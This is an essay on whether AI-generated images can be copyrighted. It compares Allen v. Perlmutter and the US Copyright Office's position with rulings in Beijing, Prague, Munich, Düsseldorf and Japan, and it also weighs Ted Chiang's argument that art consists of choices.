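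In September 2024 Allen sued the Office. American law would also have let him sue someone who copied the picture, even though the Office had refused his application. Suing the Office limits what he can win. The judge reviews the decision on the evidence the Office had, and the government argues that the judge can at most send the application back for the Office to reconsider. The two sides also disagree about how much the judge should defer to the Office. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, but the government says this does not cover applying a settled rule to a particular picture.

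As far as public reports show, Judge William J. Martinez has not ruled. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists the government's brief, reported on 20 January 2026, as the latest development.

### Allen's claim to have realised a vision

In August 2025 Allen asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he relied heavily on the low standard of creativity in *Feist* and argued that a picture that had won a state art competition could not be called "garden variety". This does not answer the Office's objection that most of the creativity in the picture was not Allen's, since the Office never said that the picture lacked creativity.

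Allen has a stronger argument in *Sarony*. The justices protected a photograph although a machine had formed the image, because they could see what the photographer had decided. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), an article for lawyers, quotes Allen's view that a court should look for the creative elements an author controlled, "not reasons not to" protect the work. It also reports his complaint that no court has turned a photographer away for failing to dictate the specific results. He seems to be right that courts have been lenient about this. But his own method requires him to name the elements he controlled, and his motion says only that at least some of the work reflects his decisions. That is very probably true, but it is a reason to register some of the work, which the Office had offered to do.

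Allen also relies on Judge Frank's remark about the startled mezzotint engraver to argue that he could adopt whatever he had not planned. He needs this argument less if he can show that the picture matches a plan, and his best passages are about the plan. Allen says that if Midjourney's engineers had trained it on different pictures, he would have kept revising his prompts until he got what he wanted. On this account, his idea stayed the same while the machine's output varied, and he stopped when the output matched his idea. This differs from a visitor finding a painting she likes in a gallery, because she had no picture in mind when she came in.

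This would be a good argument if the idea were detailed enough. But Allen also says he was only "somewhat satisfied" with the last set of pictures, and that he finished three images and preferred one of them. If all three came from the same idea, the idea did not determine which picture he would end up with. His lawyer told the Office that Allen had accepted the Midjourney picture because he was "aesthetically attracted to it" and because it was similar to what he intended, but he could have been attracted to features he had never thought of.

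The complaint repeatedly compares Allen to a film director whose cameraman needs another take. Allen notes that the record for takes of a single scene with dialogue is 148. The comparison can also count against him. He says himself that a director in this position would usually replace the cameraman, which suggests someone who cannot get his instructions carried out. Alexander Lindsay, the director of the *Titanic* film, also had storyboards to show what he wanted.

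A narrower argument concerns the Office's own test. Its manual still uses the 1965 question of whether a machine "conceived and executed" the elements of authorship. Allen reads the "and" strictly, so that the Office can refuse only if a machine did both, and cannot refuse a person who did the conceiving. The government reads the same words to mean that an author must both conceive and execute. The grammar slightly favours Allen, but his reading would make a customer the author of any picture that a machine produced from her idea, and copyright does not protect ideas. Elsewhere Allen argues in the alternative, as lawyers often do, that the 1965 question has no legal force. The judge could reasonably give the "and" little weight.

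### Edward Lee's objection to the Office's test

The law professor Edward Lee filed a brief in support of Allen. He told the judge that this was the first time a federal court had reviewed the Office's test in a case about prompts, and argued that the refusal contradicted both the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions. He had argued more fully in a law review article, *Prompting Progress*, which objects to four things he thinks the Office demands of authors: having sufficient control, avoiding randomness, predicting the final work, and dictating specific results. He finds none of these demands in the Constitution, the Copyright Act or the Supreme Court's precedents.

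Lee has a strong point about prediction and randomness, since many authors, including Pollock, would fail a test that required them to predict the result or exclude randomness. But the Office now says that it requires neither. In its brief, it treats the randomness in Midjourney's pictures as evidence about who determined what they look like, and denies that randomness alone bars registration. The Office does still require control, a word that does not appear in the statute's description of what copyright protects. But the Supreme Court said in James Earl Reid's case that an author is generally the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression, and it is difficult to see how someone could do this without controlling any of the expression. Lee's objection is therefore stronger against the amount of control the Office requires than against its requiring any.

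### Twelve owls from one prompt

The government responds mainly that Allen's prompts were ideas. He described a tone, a style and a kind of scene, and a very large number of pictures could have fitted that description. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user may get a poem that is about copyright and sounds like Shakespeare, but the program has determined the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. The Office compares the user to a collector who commissions a painting, looks at several attempts and accepts one.

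The Office's most vivid evidence comes from Midjourney's instructions to users, which include a page of twelve pictures all made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". Each shows a green ceramic jug in the shape of an owl, but the jugs differ in shape, shade and the colour of the owl's eyes. The Office argues that if one prompt can lead to such different pictures, the person who wrote it cannot be the one who turned the idea into expression. Midjourney also warns users that the program will randomise anything they leave out, and that someone who asks for a party with no cake will probably get a cake. The record also includes four rabbits made from a prompt for a happy white rabbit with low ears. Several had their ears up, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

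This is good evidence about short prompts but weaker evidence about Allen's, which may have been much longer. He has little ground to complain about that difference, since he refused to show them. The government replies that no written description of a complicated picture could cover everything important in it. That is true, but it doesn't prove that Allen wrote no part of the picture's expression, because a person can be the author of some of a work without determining all of it. The Office accepts this when it registers edited pictures.

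The owls suggest a more exact way of dividing the credit, which Allen could have tried on his own prompts. The first step is to keep the prompt, change the random seed, and see which features survive. In the twelve jugs, only the green glaze and the owl shape do, and those are too general to own. With a longer prompt more might survive, such as three women on the left with their backs to the viewer. A feature can also survive because the model produces it whatever the prompt, so the second step is to change the words and check that the feature changes with them. Features that pass both tests came from the user's words. A judge would still have to decide whether they amounted to expression, but the argument would be about particular features of the picture and not about whether prompting in general is creative.

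The government gives Allen's 114 hours no weight, which is correct as law because copyright has not rewarded labour since *Feist*. But the Office also treats the 624 attempts as a sign that Allen lacked control, since he had to keep trying until something acceptable appeared. Repetition alone doesn't show this, because a painter may repaint a shadow twenty times with complete control over each attempt. The test should be whether the attempts build on one another. The government addresses this better in a footnote than in the main text of its brief, saying that nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that at each stage he could only take the whole image or reject it.

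Allen would reply that the earlier prompts influenced him. He says he noted the effect of each word and its position, and developed a "writing technique" from what he learned. Like Pollock's familiarity with his paint, this knowledge should count to some degree. It would help explain why the 624th prompt was better than the first, but it would not mean that Allen decided anything the prompt left unsaid.

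### The cat with the pipe

The U.S. Copyright Office had set out its general position a year earlier, in January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. It concluded that existing law could deal with generated works, and that "prompts do not alone provide sufficient control" given the technology then in general use. In its report, the Office tested its own prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, followed by a long string of terms about lighting, fog and sharpness. The image matched only part of the prompt. It included the glasses and pipe but not the highly detailed wood. The program also determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper.

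Nobody who wrote that prompt would have asked for the hand, so the example shows that one picture can contain both the user's words and the program's additions. But the Office chose an example with an obvious mistake, and a user who noticed the hand would have asked for another picture without it. The Office answers that asking again does not change the analysis. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes its statement that the final output, however many times the user revises the prompt, "reflects the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation". The blog compares this to claiming copyright in something one has found. The comparison is a little harsh on someone who has ruled out a hand and got a picture without one, because she has determined that part of the result, even if nobody could own the absence of a hand.

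The Office recognised other ways for a person to become the author of part of a generated picture. She can supply her own work at the start. The artist Kristina Kashtanova gave an image generator an ink drawing of a masked face with roses growing from it and a prompt asking for a realistic version. The outline of the mask, the arrangement of the stems and the placing of the leaves were all visible in the result, so the Office registered the picture but limited the copyright to what remained visible of the drawing. A person can also change the output afterwards, by painting over it or by using a tool that regenerates only the region she selects. The Office said such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control where individual elements go, and that it would judge the results case by case.

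In practice, it has registered such works. It counted hundreds in January 2025 and thousands a year later, and each registration covers only the human contribution.

### Zarya of the Dawn and a slice of cheese

Kashtanova had already tested the Office's position with a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. The Office registered it in 2022, then learned that Kashtanova had made the pictures with Midjourney, and replaced the registration with a narrower one in February 2023. Kashtanova described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts", but the Office decided that this did not make Kashtanova the author of the pictures. The new registration covered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the pictures and words on each page, so a rival publisher could copy the image from a single panel but not a whole page.

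The second decision is harder to fit with what the Office told Allen. Kent Keirsey, who ran Invoke, a company that makes image-generating software, produced *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture of a woman with a fractured, glass-like face and a slice of cheese melting on her head. He began with a generated picture. About thirty-five times, he selected a region, had the program fill it with something new, and chose what to keep. The Office first refused to register the work. After Keirsey sent a video of the process, the Office registered it in January 2025 for the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of AI-generated material.

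Keirsey and Allen both chose from what a program offered them, and neither drew any of the material. Keirsey chose thirty-five fragments and decided where each would go within one picture, while Allen chose a whole picture after 624 rounds of prompts. The Office protects Keirsey's work and not Allen's because Keirsey can point to choices he made inside the picture, such as where he put an eye. This applies the law of compilations to a single image. Keirsey's copyright covers the combination but probably not the cheese itself, which someone else could cut out and use.

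A third applicant, Ankit Sahni, should be in a stronger position than either. He photographed a sunset over a building and had a program redo the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused him too, saying that the program had generated the expressive elements. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that a company, Suryast, has now sued in California over the refusal. Sahni framed the view himself, and the building is presumably in the same place in the output as in his photograph. If Kashtanova could own the parts of a drawing that remained visible in the output, it is hard to see why Sahni could not own the visible parts of a photograph. He may not be able to own much more, since the program produced the brushwork.

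### What choosing one picture out of 2,496 can settle

A rough calculation, which nobody has put to the court, illustrates how little a choice among whole pictures can determine. Suppose each of Allen's 624 prompts produced four pictures, and he chose one of the 2,496. Information theorists measure a choice in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Allen's choice would carry at most log₂(2,496), or about 11.3 bits, while an ordinary compressed image file of 200 kilobytes contains 1.6 million bits.

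The comparison with the file is unfair to Allen, because most of those bits describe fine texture that no painter would plan either. A fairer comparison is with features that a viewer would notice, such as where the tallest woman stands and which way she faces. If a picture has ten such features and each could have come out in four ways, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible versions. If the prompt fixed none of the features and every version was equally likely, Allen would have had roughly one chance in 420 of finding a version that matched a complete plan. With five features there are only 1,024 versions, and he would very probably have found a match. So by choosing among the images, Allen could have settled about five features beyond any that his words had fixed.

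A street photographer who waits for a red bus to pass a blue door gets credit for that feature of the picture, even though someone else drove the bus. The comparison helps Allen only if he knew in advance which five features he was looking for. If he decided that he liked the tallest woman on the left only when he saw her there, his 11.3 bits of selection reflect his taste rather than a prior intention.

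A photographer could object that the same reasoning would count against many photographs. Choosing one frame from a contact sheet of thirty-six carries only 5.2 bits, less than half of Allen's figure, and no court has denied a photographer copyright for that reason. American judges have required very little of photographers. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces this attitude to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had to decide whether a circus advertisement could have copyright. It recounts that he called a copy "the personal reaction of an individual upon nature" and thought that personality always contains something unique. On that view, even a small choice might be enough for copyright.

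The photographer, though, already had copyright in all thirty-six frames before she chose one from the contact sheet, because she had stood somewhere, pointed the camera and pressed the button for each. Allen did not choose the pictures he rejected, so his claim to each of them would have rested on the prompt alone.

The objection does show that bits are a poor measure of authorship in general. A poet is the author of an entire haiku, though it contains very few bits. Rural's telephone directory contained a great many, but Rural was not their author, because it had invented nothing except the four fictitious names. Measured in bits, a photographer who takes a snapshot may decide little more than someone who writes a careful prompt. The calculation is useful only against the claim that choosing among enough finished pictures amounts to designing one.

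Researchers have tried to build a better measure. Yueqi Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, ask how much a person's input tells us about the output, as a share of all the information the output contains. If p(y) is the probability that a model would produce a given text without the person's input, and p(y|x) the probability that it would do so with the input, the share is

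log₂[p(y|x) / p(y)] ÷ −log₂ p(y)

Suppose that a model would produce a certain poem with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by itself and 2⁻⁶⁰ after reading the user's notes. The notes then account for 40 of the poem's 100 bits, or 40 per cent. This measure quantifies something that the Office's word "control" leaves vague, and it gives more credit for notes that make the poem more likely. But it does not depend on who wrote the notes, so a user who pasted in someone else's sonnet and had the model correct the spelling would score close to 100 per cent, though she is not the sonnet's author. The measure also does not separate ideas from expression. It could support a claim to authorship, but a court could not use it in place of one.

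### Models that change one thing at a time

The 11.3-bit figure also depends on how Allen worked. If he had picked one picture out of four and the program had built the next four from it, each round would have added at most two bits to his earlier choices, for a maximum of 1,248 bits over 624 rounds. Allen did this at least once, with the variations feature. Otherwise, on the government's account, he started afresh each time, so he could wait for a better picture but could not fix one he already had.

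Newer programs let people change part of a picture and keep most of the rest. Users can upload a sketch or a photograph and ask the program to move a lamp or change a coat from red to green, although it may still alter things they wanted to leave alone. By the end of 2026, ordinary users had been able to ask for such changes for more than a year and a half. The U.S. Copyright Office says in a footnote that Allen's case does not concern the models that have allowed step-by-step editing since early 2025. It cites *No Elephants*, a March 2025 blog post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. The title refers to a request that image generators used to get wrong. When asked for a room with no elephants, they tended to draw one. Mollick found that a newer model could leave the elephant out.

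The Office published its conclusion about prompts two months before Mollick's post. It tied that conclusion to the technology of the day and promised to keep watching, so it has room to change its mind, though it need not change much. A user who gets the coat changed to green has fixed one feature, but the program has still chosen the shade and the way the cloth hangs. The Office could rightly call that single request one more instruction to a commissioned artist. After eighty requests, she may have settled the position of every figure and the colour of every coat, and her case will be much closer to Keirsey's than to Allen's. If the program kept the rest of the picture still while she worked, she can also explain why each of those things is where it is.

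She will also find this easier to prove if she keeps a record of each request and the resulting picture. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* advises artists to do so, and Keirsey's video seems to have changed the Office's mind. Allen chose to keep his prompts secret. Even with a full record, she would probably have to disclaim whatever was left of the first picture the program gave her, unless it was a trivial part of the whole. The Office told Allen that his case was not close on this point, but that future cases might be.

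## The Beijing Internet Court's picture ruling and decisions in other countries

Two months after the U.S. Copyright Office refused Allen's application for the last time, the Beijing Internet Court recognised the user of another image model as an author. The user, whom the judgment calls only Li, described four attempts, compared with Allen's 624, but showed the court the full prompt.

In February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman in evening light. Li posted it on the social media platform Little Red Book as *Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze* and tagged it as an AI illustration. A few days later a blogger named Liu used the picture, without the watermark that carried Li's user number, to illustrate a poem about love among peach blossoms. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan, about $700.

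### How Li made the portrait

The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) records the process in detail. Li began by downloading two models that other people had made, one for realistic Asian faces and one for women in traditional Chinese dress. Li then entered a prompt of about twenty-five terms, asking for a realistic colour photo of a "Japan idol" with dreamy black eyes and reddish-brown plaits, outdoors in the golden hour before sunset. A second list, called a negative prompt, named things to avoid, such as cartoons, bad hands and missing fingers. Li had written one group of terms on that list and copied all the others from an online forum. The pictures followed in four steps:

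1. Li set the number of denoising rounds to 33 and the seed to 2692150200, and generated a first picture.
2. Li changed the weight of the second model to 0.75 and generated another.
3. Li changed the seed to 2692150199 and left everything else alone.
4. Li added terms such as "shy", "cool pose" and "viewing at camera". Liu used the picture that came out of this step.

Chinese law protects original intellectual achievements in literature, art and science. The judges found that Li had provided intellectual input by designing the woman in the picture, choosing and ordering the prompts, adjusting the settings and picking the result. To be original, the picture also had to be Li's independent work and show personal expression. The judges accepted that the model had drawn most of the lines and colours, but they thought that Li had designed the woman through the prompts and the composition through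 the settings, and that the revisions showed "aesthetic choice and personal judgment".

The judges excluded "mechanical" achievements, which come out the same whoever follows the procedure. During the trial Li changed individual words and settings and got different pictures, and the judges concluded that the portrait was not mechanical. This demonstration is weaker evidence than they thought, because changing the seed from 2692150199 to 2692150200 also gives a different picture, and choosing between those numbers expresses nothing.

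The judges gave a better standard in the judgment, that a picture reflects its user more when the request differs from other people's and describes the visual elements and composition more specifically. Li's prompt meets this standard only moderately well. Reddish-brown plaits are specific enough for a viewer to notice, but "perfect skin" and "masterpiece" could appear in almost anyone's prompt. The settings affected the composition less than the judges suggested, though Li had learned from experiments that the frame's proportions tend to determine whether the model shows a face or a whole figure.

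### The painter, the camera and the developer

The judges compared image models with cameras. People once needed great skill to record how something looked. Cameras made this easier and smartphones made it easier still, yet a phone photograph has copyright if it shows the photographer's original input. The judges described the development of technology as a gradual outsourcing of human work to machines. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that prompting is too easy to count as authorship, but it does not show that a prompt determines anything in the picture the way a tourist's position determines the viewpoint of a photograph.

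They also discussed the American comparison between writing a prompt and commissioning a painter. They agreed that the two are similar and that the painter would normally be the creator. But they said that a painter has her own will and puts her own judgements into the picture, whereas current models have no free will and are not legal persons. They therefore considered the person writing the prompt the only possible creator, and the model a tool that person used.

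This argument assumes that somebody must be the creator, but there may be nobody, as with the customer who wanted three pears.

The judges ruled out the model's developer as the author because the developer had put intellectual effort into making a tool, but had no wish to make this portrait and had not determined in advance what it would show. The developer had also given up any claim to the output in the licence. These reasons seem right, but if determining the content in advance matters for the developer, it should matter for Li too, and Li had determined only some of the portrait's features in advance.

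The court ordered Liu to post an apology online for at least 24 hours and to pay Li 500 yuan (about $70), the lowest award the statute allowed. Liu had argued that such pictures are nearly worthless, citing a listing that offered more than 12,000 generated images of women for 9.9 yuan. The judges replied that nobody had shown those images to be comparable to Li's in originality or use. They also said that users should label generated pictures, and they approved of Li's tag. Lim and Zhao (2025) report in *China's First AI-Generated Picture Copyright Infringement Case* that the judgment has taken effect and serves as a reference for similar cases.

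### Chinese claimants who kept no records

According to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, the Changshu People's Court was the second in China to grant copyright in a generated picture, and its reasoning was much like that of the Beijing judges. The Zhangjiagang People's Court then refused protection in a dispute over pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. *A Chinese Court Finds That AI-Generated Images Are Not Protected by Copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) argues that this refusal was not a general ban on protecting generated pictures, just as the two earlier decisions did not guarantee protection for all of them. It adds that the case may bring later Chinese decisions closer to American practice.

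The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim in a case it announced in September 2025. Zhou, a content creator, claimed to have generated a picture called *Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant* and shared it in a group chat. A company that had been working with Zhou used the picture in its publicity. The company replied that it and Zhou had chosen the material and the prompts together.

Zhou had no record of the original process and tried to recreate it for the court. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains that this failed because Zhou had used a function that generates a text description of a finished picture. Anyone with the picture, including the company, could have done the same. The judges rejected the recreation as an "after-the-fact simulation", and Zhou lost again on appeal.

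Li had also relied on a recreation, but Li could reproduce the disputed portrait by entering the same prompts, settings and seed. A person who had merely found the picture could hardly do that. A seed can therefore be excellent evidence of who ran the program, though it does not reflect anyone's personality.

The pendant case therefore requires proof but does not change the rule in *Li*. Wang Yanjie, a judge who commented on it, said that the burden of proof is the same as for other works and recommended keeping prompts, sketches and records of each selection and change. Wang also said that judges need to look harder at whether a particular user contributed anything original, because generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one. That approach could make the rule stricter in practice, since a claimant with perfect records of an unoriginal prompt could, and probably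 should, lose.

### A contract signing in Prague

Six weeks before *Li*, the Municipal Court of Prague refused copyright protection for a much simpler picture. The claimant had asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a law office in Prague, and told it to "Show only hands". A local law firm copied the picture onto its website.

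IPKat (2024) reports that the claim failed because the claimant offered no evidence of authorship except its own testimony. The court also held that the picture was not a work, because it did not result from a natural person's creative activity. Fučík (2024), in *Artificial intelligence cannot create an author's work, the court stated*, reports that the court said the prompt was at most the theme of a work or an idea. Nobody appealed, so the judgment is final.

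According to IPKat, the court left open the possibility of authorship for a claimant with better evidence. That reading fits the part of the judgment about proof, but fits less well with the remark that the claimant had not personally created the picture because AI had helped to make it. Taken literally, that remark would exclude every prompter, however detailed the prompt. The point about themes is sounder and would have been enough. "Show only hands" affects the framing, for which photographers get credit, but it is a single instruction, and the program determined whose hands appeared, how they held the pen and the angle of view.

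### Three logos and a diving dog

A German plaintiff presented much better evidence. He had used a generative model to make three logos for his website. He had been arguing with an acquaintance about whether such pictures could have copyright, so he told him about the logos and warned that using them would lead to a lawsuit. The acquaintance copied them. The Munich Local Court suspected that the two men were in court partly out of academic interest, but it agreed to decide the case.

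AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) starts from the European Union's test of free and creative choices. The Munich court held that a prompter can be an author, and that the creative influence may build up over a series of prompts. But the creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output so much that the output as a whole counts as the person's own original creation.

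None of the logos passed:

- **A laptop with a floating law book.** The plaintiff had written two lines asking for a "simple but unusual" logo.
- **An envelope in front of a columned building.** He had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. Much of it asked for qualities such as "modern, minimal, and distinctly original". It also offered the program a choice of waves, rays or concentric circles, and told it to add other colours to navy blue if it thought them a good fit. The court compared this prompt to a written order to a human designer.
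- **A handshake with a ringing bell.** He had chosen one of four suggestions and then asked for changes. Some corrected errors, and others were requests such as making the bell "look more artistic".

The court gave no weight to the time he had spent or to his paid subscription. It was right about the envelope, because he had used many of those 1,700 characters to leave decisions to the program.

The handshake logo is a harder case. The plaintiff had specified that the hand in a suit sleeve should have darker skin and the other hand lighter skin, "to represent diversity". That choice had a meaning and is visible in the logo. The court described his instructions as at best a minor influence on features that the program had already shaped. The result is still defensible, since a handshake between people of different skin colours is an idea that designers could draw in many ways. But requiring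 his choices to dominate the whole logo seems too strict. In *Painer*, the Court of Justice counted a photographer's choices of background, framing and light without asking whether they dominated the portrait.

Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author* defends the Munich decision by contrasting the logos with Gerhard Richter's 2007 window for Cologne Cathedral. A computer arranged the window's 11,263 glass squares, partly at random. Richter had chosen 72 colours to match the medieval windows and decided how the patterns would mirror each other. When the random arrangement produced shapes that looked like numbers or faces, he changed them by hand. The comparison is useful because Richter set narrow limits on chance and then corrected the result. The article also cites a 2025 Cologne appeal decision as a sign that German judges now accept computers as tools. That decision is weaker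 support, since nobody disputed the window's copyright and the judges didn't need to explain why it existed.

The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court considered an AI-generated picture in April 2026, in a case where the user was the defendant. He had uploaded a photograph by a former business partner, who specialised in pictures of dogs diving for toys, and the AI system produced a diving dog in a rather comical style. German law allows free adaptations of other people's works, but the court held that this exception applies only if the new picture is itself a work. The judges had asked the man to explain his prompts and creative decisions. According to heise's *AI images in copyright law*, he could not or would not, so they refused to treat his picture as a work.

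He still won, because the generated dog differed from the photographed one in perspective, anatomy and movement, and he had taken only the idea of a dog reaching for a toy underwater. The photographer's copyright covered such things as her framing and lighting. However, he could not have stopped others from copying his own picture.

Heise lists a conscious, creative selection among many intermediate results as one way to become an author. D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* reports that simply selecting from several suggestions is not enough. The Munich judgment may reconcile the two, since it allows selection to count toward authorship alongside sufficiently individual instructions but not by itself.

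European judges also use evidence of the process differently from the judges in Beijing. The Beijing court treated Li's choices and revisions directly as signs of personal expression. The court in Munich read the plaintiff's undisputed records to see whether his instructions had shaped the logos in a clearly identifiable way, because the European rule requires judges to find the creative choices in the object itself.

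### Twenty thousand prompts in Japan

Japanese police have gone further than the courts there in treating AI-generated pictures as protected by copyright. In November 2025, police in Chiba referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly using someone else's AI-generated picture as a book cover without permission. The OECD's *First Copyright Violation Case Involving AI-Generated Images in Japan* (2025) describes the case as the country's first legal action of this kind. The picture's creator told police that he had entered more than 20,000 prompts into Stable Diffusion to make it, and they concluded that he owned the copyright.

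The police view is not a court ruling, and Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) notes that no Japanese court had yet found generated output copyrightable, so a prosecution could set an important precedent. The police did have guidance that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published in March 2024. According to Automaton's *Japan's legal experts think AI-generated images can qualify as copyrighted works*, it calls for an overall assessment of factors including the quantity and content of the prompts and the number of attempts.

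The content of the prompts should matter far more than the number of pictures. If the man had picked one picture out of 20,000 unrelated ones, his choice would carry about 14.3 bits of information, only three more than Allen's choice among 2,496. His claim is much stronger if each prompt built on the previous picture, and a court would need to see the prompts to know whether they did.

### Whether Li's words were expression or an idea

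The U.S. Copyright Office would almost certainly have refused to register Li's portrait as it stood. Yet the Office and the Beijing judges both require a human author, both say that copyright does not protect ideas, and neither thinks that Li drew the lines. They disagree about the choice of words and settings, which the judges treated as Li's personal expression and the Office would treat as a set of ideas that the program expressed.

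A prompt can be its writer's expression even if the resulting picture is not. A long prompt may be original as a piece of writing, and *Copyright in AI Prompts* (Sookman, 2026) describes a Midjourney user who sued in China on that basis after someone used his published prompts to generate similar images. But a person who owns the wording of a description does not automatically own every picture that fits it. The Beijing judgment offers very little argument for moving from Li's choices in the prompt to expression in the portrait.

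That step works only for features that the words fixed. Li's prompt can explain why the woman has reddish-brown plaits and looks at the viewer in evening light, but not the line of her jaw or how the plaits fall. If Li had sent the same list to ten portrait photographers, they would have returned ten different portraits. On these facts, the American position is better.

Words can be more than ideas. A composer also writes instructions for others to carry out, and a symphony is more than an idea even before an orchestra plays it. The score fixes the pitch and length of every note, so all competent performances share them. A prompt would be much more like a score than a commission if it fixed the position of each figure and the fall of each fold, and the model reliably followed it. The Munich court and the U.S. Copyright Office both leave open the possibility of such a prompt.

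### Copied prompts and free copying

If judges reward long prompts, users will write long prompts whether or not the words do anything. *Li* shows signs of this. Bird & Bird's *Czech Court denies copyright Protection of AI-Generated Work in First Ever Ruling* counts about 150 prompts and negative prompts. Most were on the negative list, which included "bad anatomy" four times. Li had copied nearly all of that list from the forum. The Beijing judges noted the copying but did not subtract those terms from Li's contribution.

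Records could also become a formality, because a program can save every prompt and seed automatically, even for a user who has made no interesting decisions. These records would show who generated the picture, which Zhou failed to prove. A judge would still have to ask what the prompts had determined in the picture, as the Munich court did with the 1,700-character prompt.

Refusing copyright also has a drawback. heise's *Ruling in Prague* points out that people who publish generated pictures cannot use copyright to stop others from copying them, even for profit. IPKat suggests relying on contracts instead. A contract might have helped Zhou, who was working with the company that used the pendant picture, but it would not have helped Li, because Liu found the portrait through an internet search and had never agreed to any terms.

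How much this matters depends on what people lose without copyright. The Beijing judges thought copyright would encourage more people to create with new tools, but the listing of 12,000 pictures for 9.9 yuan suggests that people were making many such portraits anyway. Li was awarded only the legal minimum and an apology. Someone who had spent months shaping one picture through thousands of connected revisions would lose more, but would also have the best chance of meeting the stricter tests.

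A less obvious problem is that people have a reason to hide how they made their pictures. A reader of IPKat's post wrote that anyone generating images might be tempted to say nothing and leave the other side to prove how they were made. If Li had left off the tag and called the portrait a photograph, Liu might never have questioned the copyright.

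## Ted Chiang's argument that art is made of choices

The Beijing judges accepted Li as an author because they found Li's choices in the portrait. The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also looks for choices, but to decide who is an artist rather than who owns a copyright. In his New Yorker essay *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) proposes as a generalization that art "results from making a lot of choices", and he thinks an ordinary prompt contains far too few.

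### Ten thousand words and a hundred-word prompt

A fiction writer chooses almost every word, so a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. If a program turns that prompt into a ten-thousand-word story, Chiang sees two ways it can fill in the missing choices. It can take an average of what other writers have done, which is bland, or imitate one writer, which is derivative. He finds choices harder to count in pictures but thinks the principle is the same. A person who asks for a knight fighting a dragon leaves nearly everything else in the scene to the program.

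Chiang's best argument is that the countless small choices an artist makes while working matter as much as the few large ones she makes at the start. If someone replaced every sentence of a thriller with another that meant the same, the plot would survive but the book would probably be less exciting. In *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, an interview with Erickson (2025), Chiang discussed Philip K. Dick, who threw coins and consulted the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, to decide some of what happened in *The Man in the High Castle*. Chiang has no objection to this, because Dick still made the small choices when he wrote the novel. Most people who write prompts make the large choices and leave the small ones to the model.

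Chiang's claim about averages is less accurate. Averaging many pictures of tulips would produce a blur, while an image model produces a sharp picture, and a different one for each seed. Engineers can also train a program to avoid the typical, so it would not always be accurate to call the pictures typical instead. Anscomb's *Creating Art with AI* describes AICAN, which a team at Rutgers University trained on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art. One part generates pictures and another classifies them. The generator scores better when the classifier labels a picture as art but cannot assign it to an established style. This process neither averages pictures nor imitates one artist.

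Chiang imagines an image generator that lets someone enter tens of thousands of words over many sessions and control the result very finely, rather like Photoshop operated by text. He concedes that its user could deserve to be called an artist. He can hardly imagine a similar program for novels, since its user might have to write a hundred thousand words of prompts to get a different hundred thousand back, but he allows that this user could perhaps be the author.

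The claim in his title therefore depends partly on a prediction about business. Chiang expected companies to avoid such products because customers want a lot of output for little effort. For pictures, that prediction now seems wrong, because ordinary image programs let users change one thing at a time. His principle still applies to anyone who types a short prompt and accepts the result.

In the 2025 interview with Erickson, Chiang explained the principle in terms of control rather than the number of choices. He said that a good control system has as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls. A pilot's yoke moves in more ways than a steering wheel because an aeroplane moves in more ways than a car. The controls should also be predictable, so that a practised user knows roughly what each operation will do. He thinks short prompts meet neither requirement. This version is better than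 the first because it also covers details that an artist leaves alone, such as the streak that the painter kept in her picture of pears but could have scraped off.

### What a count of choices leaves out

Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, a reply in The Atlantic, asks what ratio of decisions to canvas size would make something art. He mentions a Georges Seurat painting with perhaps 220,000 dabs of paint. If each dab counts as a choice, the painting would contain twenty-two times as many choices as the short story in Chiang's example, but that comparison isn't useful for understanding either work.

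Wong also lists artists who gave up control. One made a famous Dada collage by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they landed. Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones, and Vera Molnar used simple algorithms to place lines and shapes. The French art establishment ridiculed Manet and Monet for paintings that seemed to take less effort than academic ones.

Monet's looser brushwork doesn't show that he made fewer decisions, because leaving out a detail is also a decision. The collage is a better counterexample. Whoever dropped the paper chose to let the strips fall rather than place each one, and viewers who know this can understand the point of the work, as they can with Duchamp's urinal or LeWitt's instructions. Chiang offered only a generalization, so he can accept some exceptions. But once he does, a small number of choices cannot by itself show that a prompted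 picture is not art.

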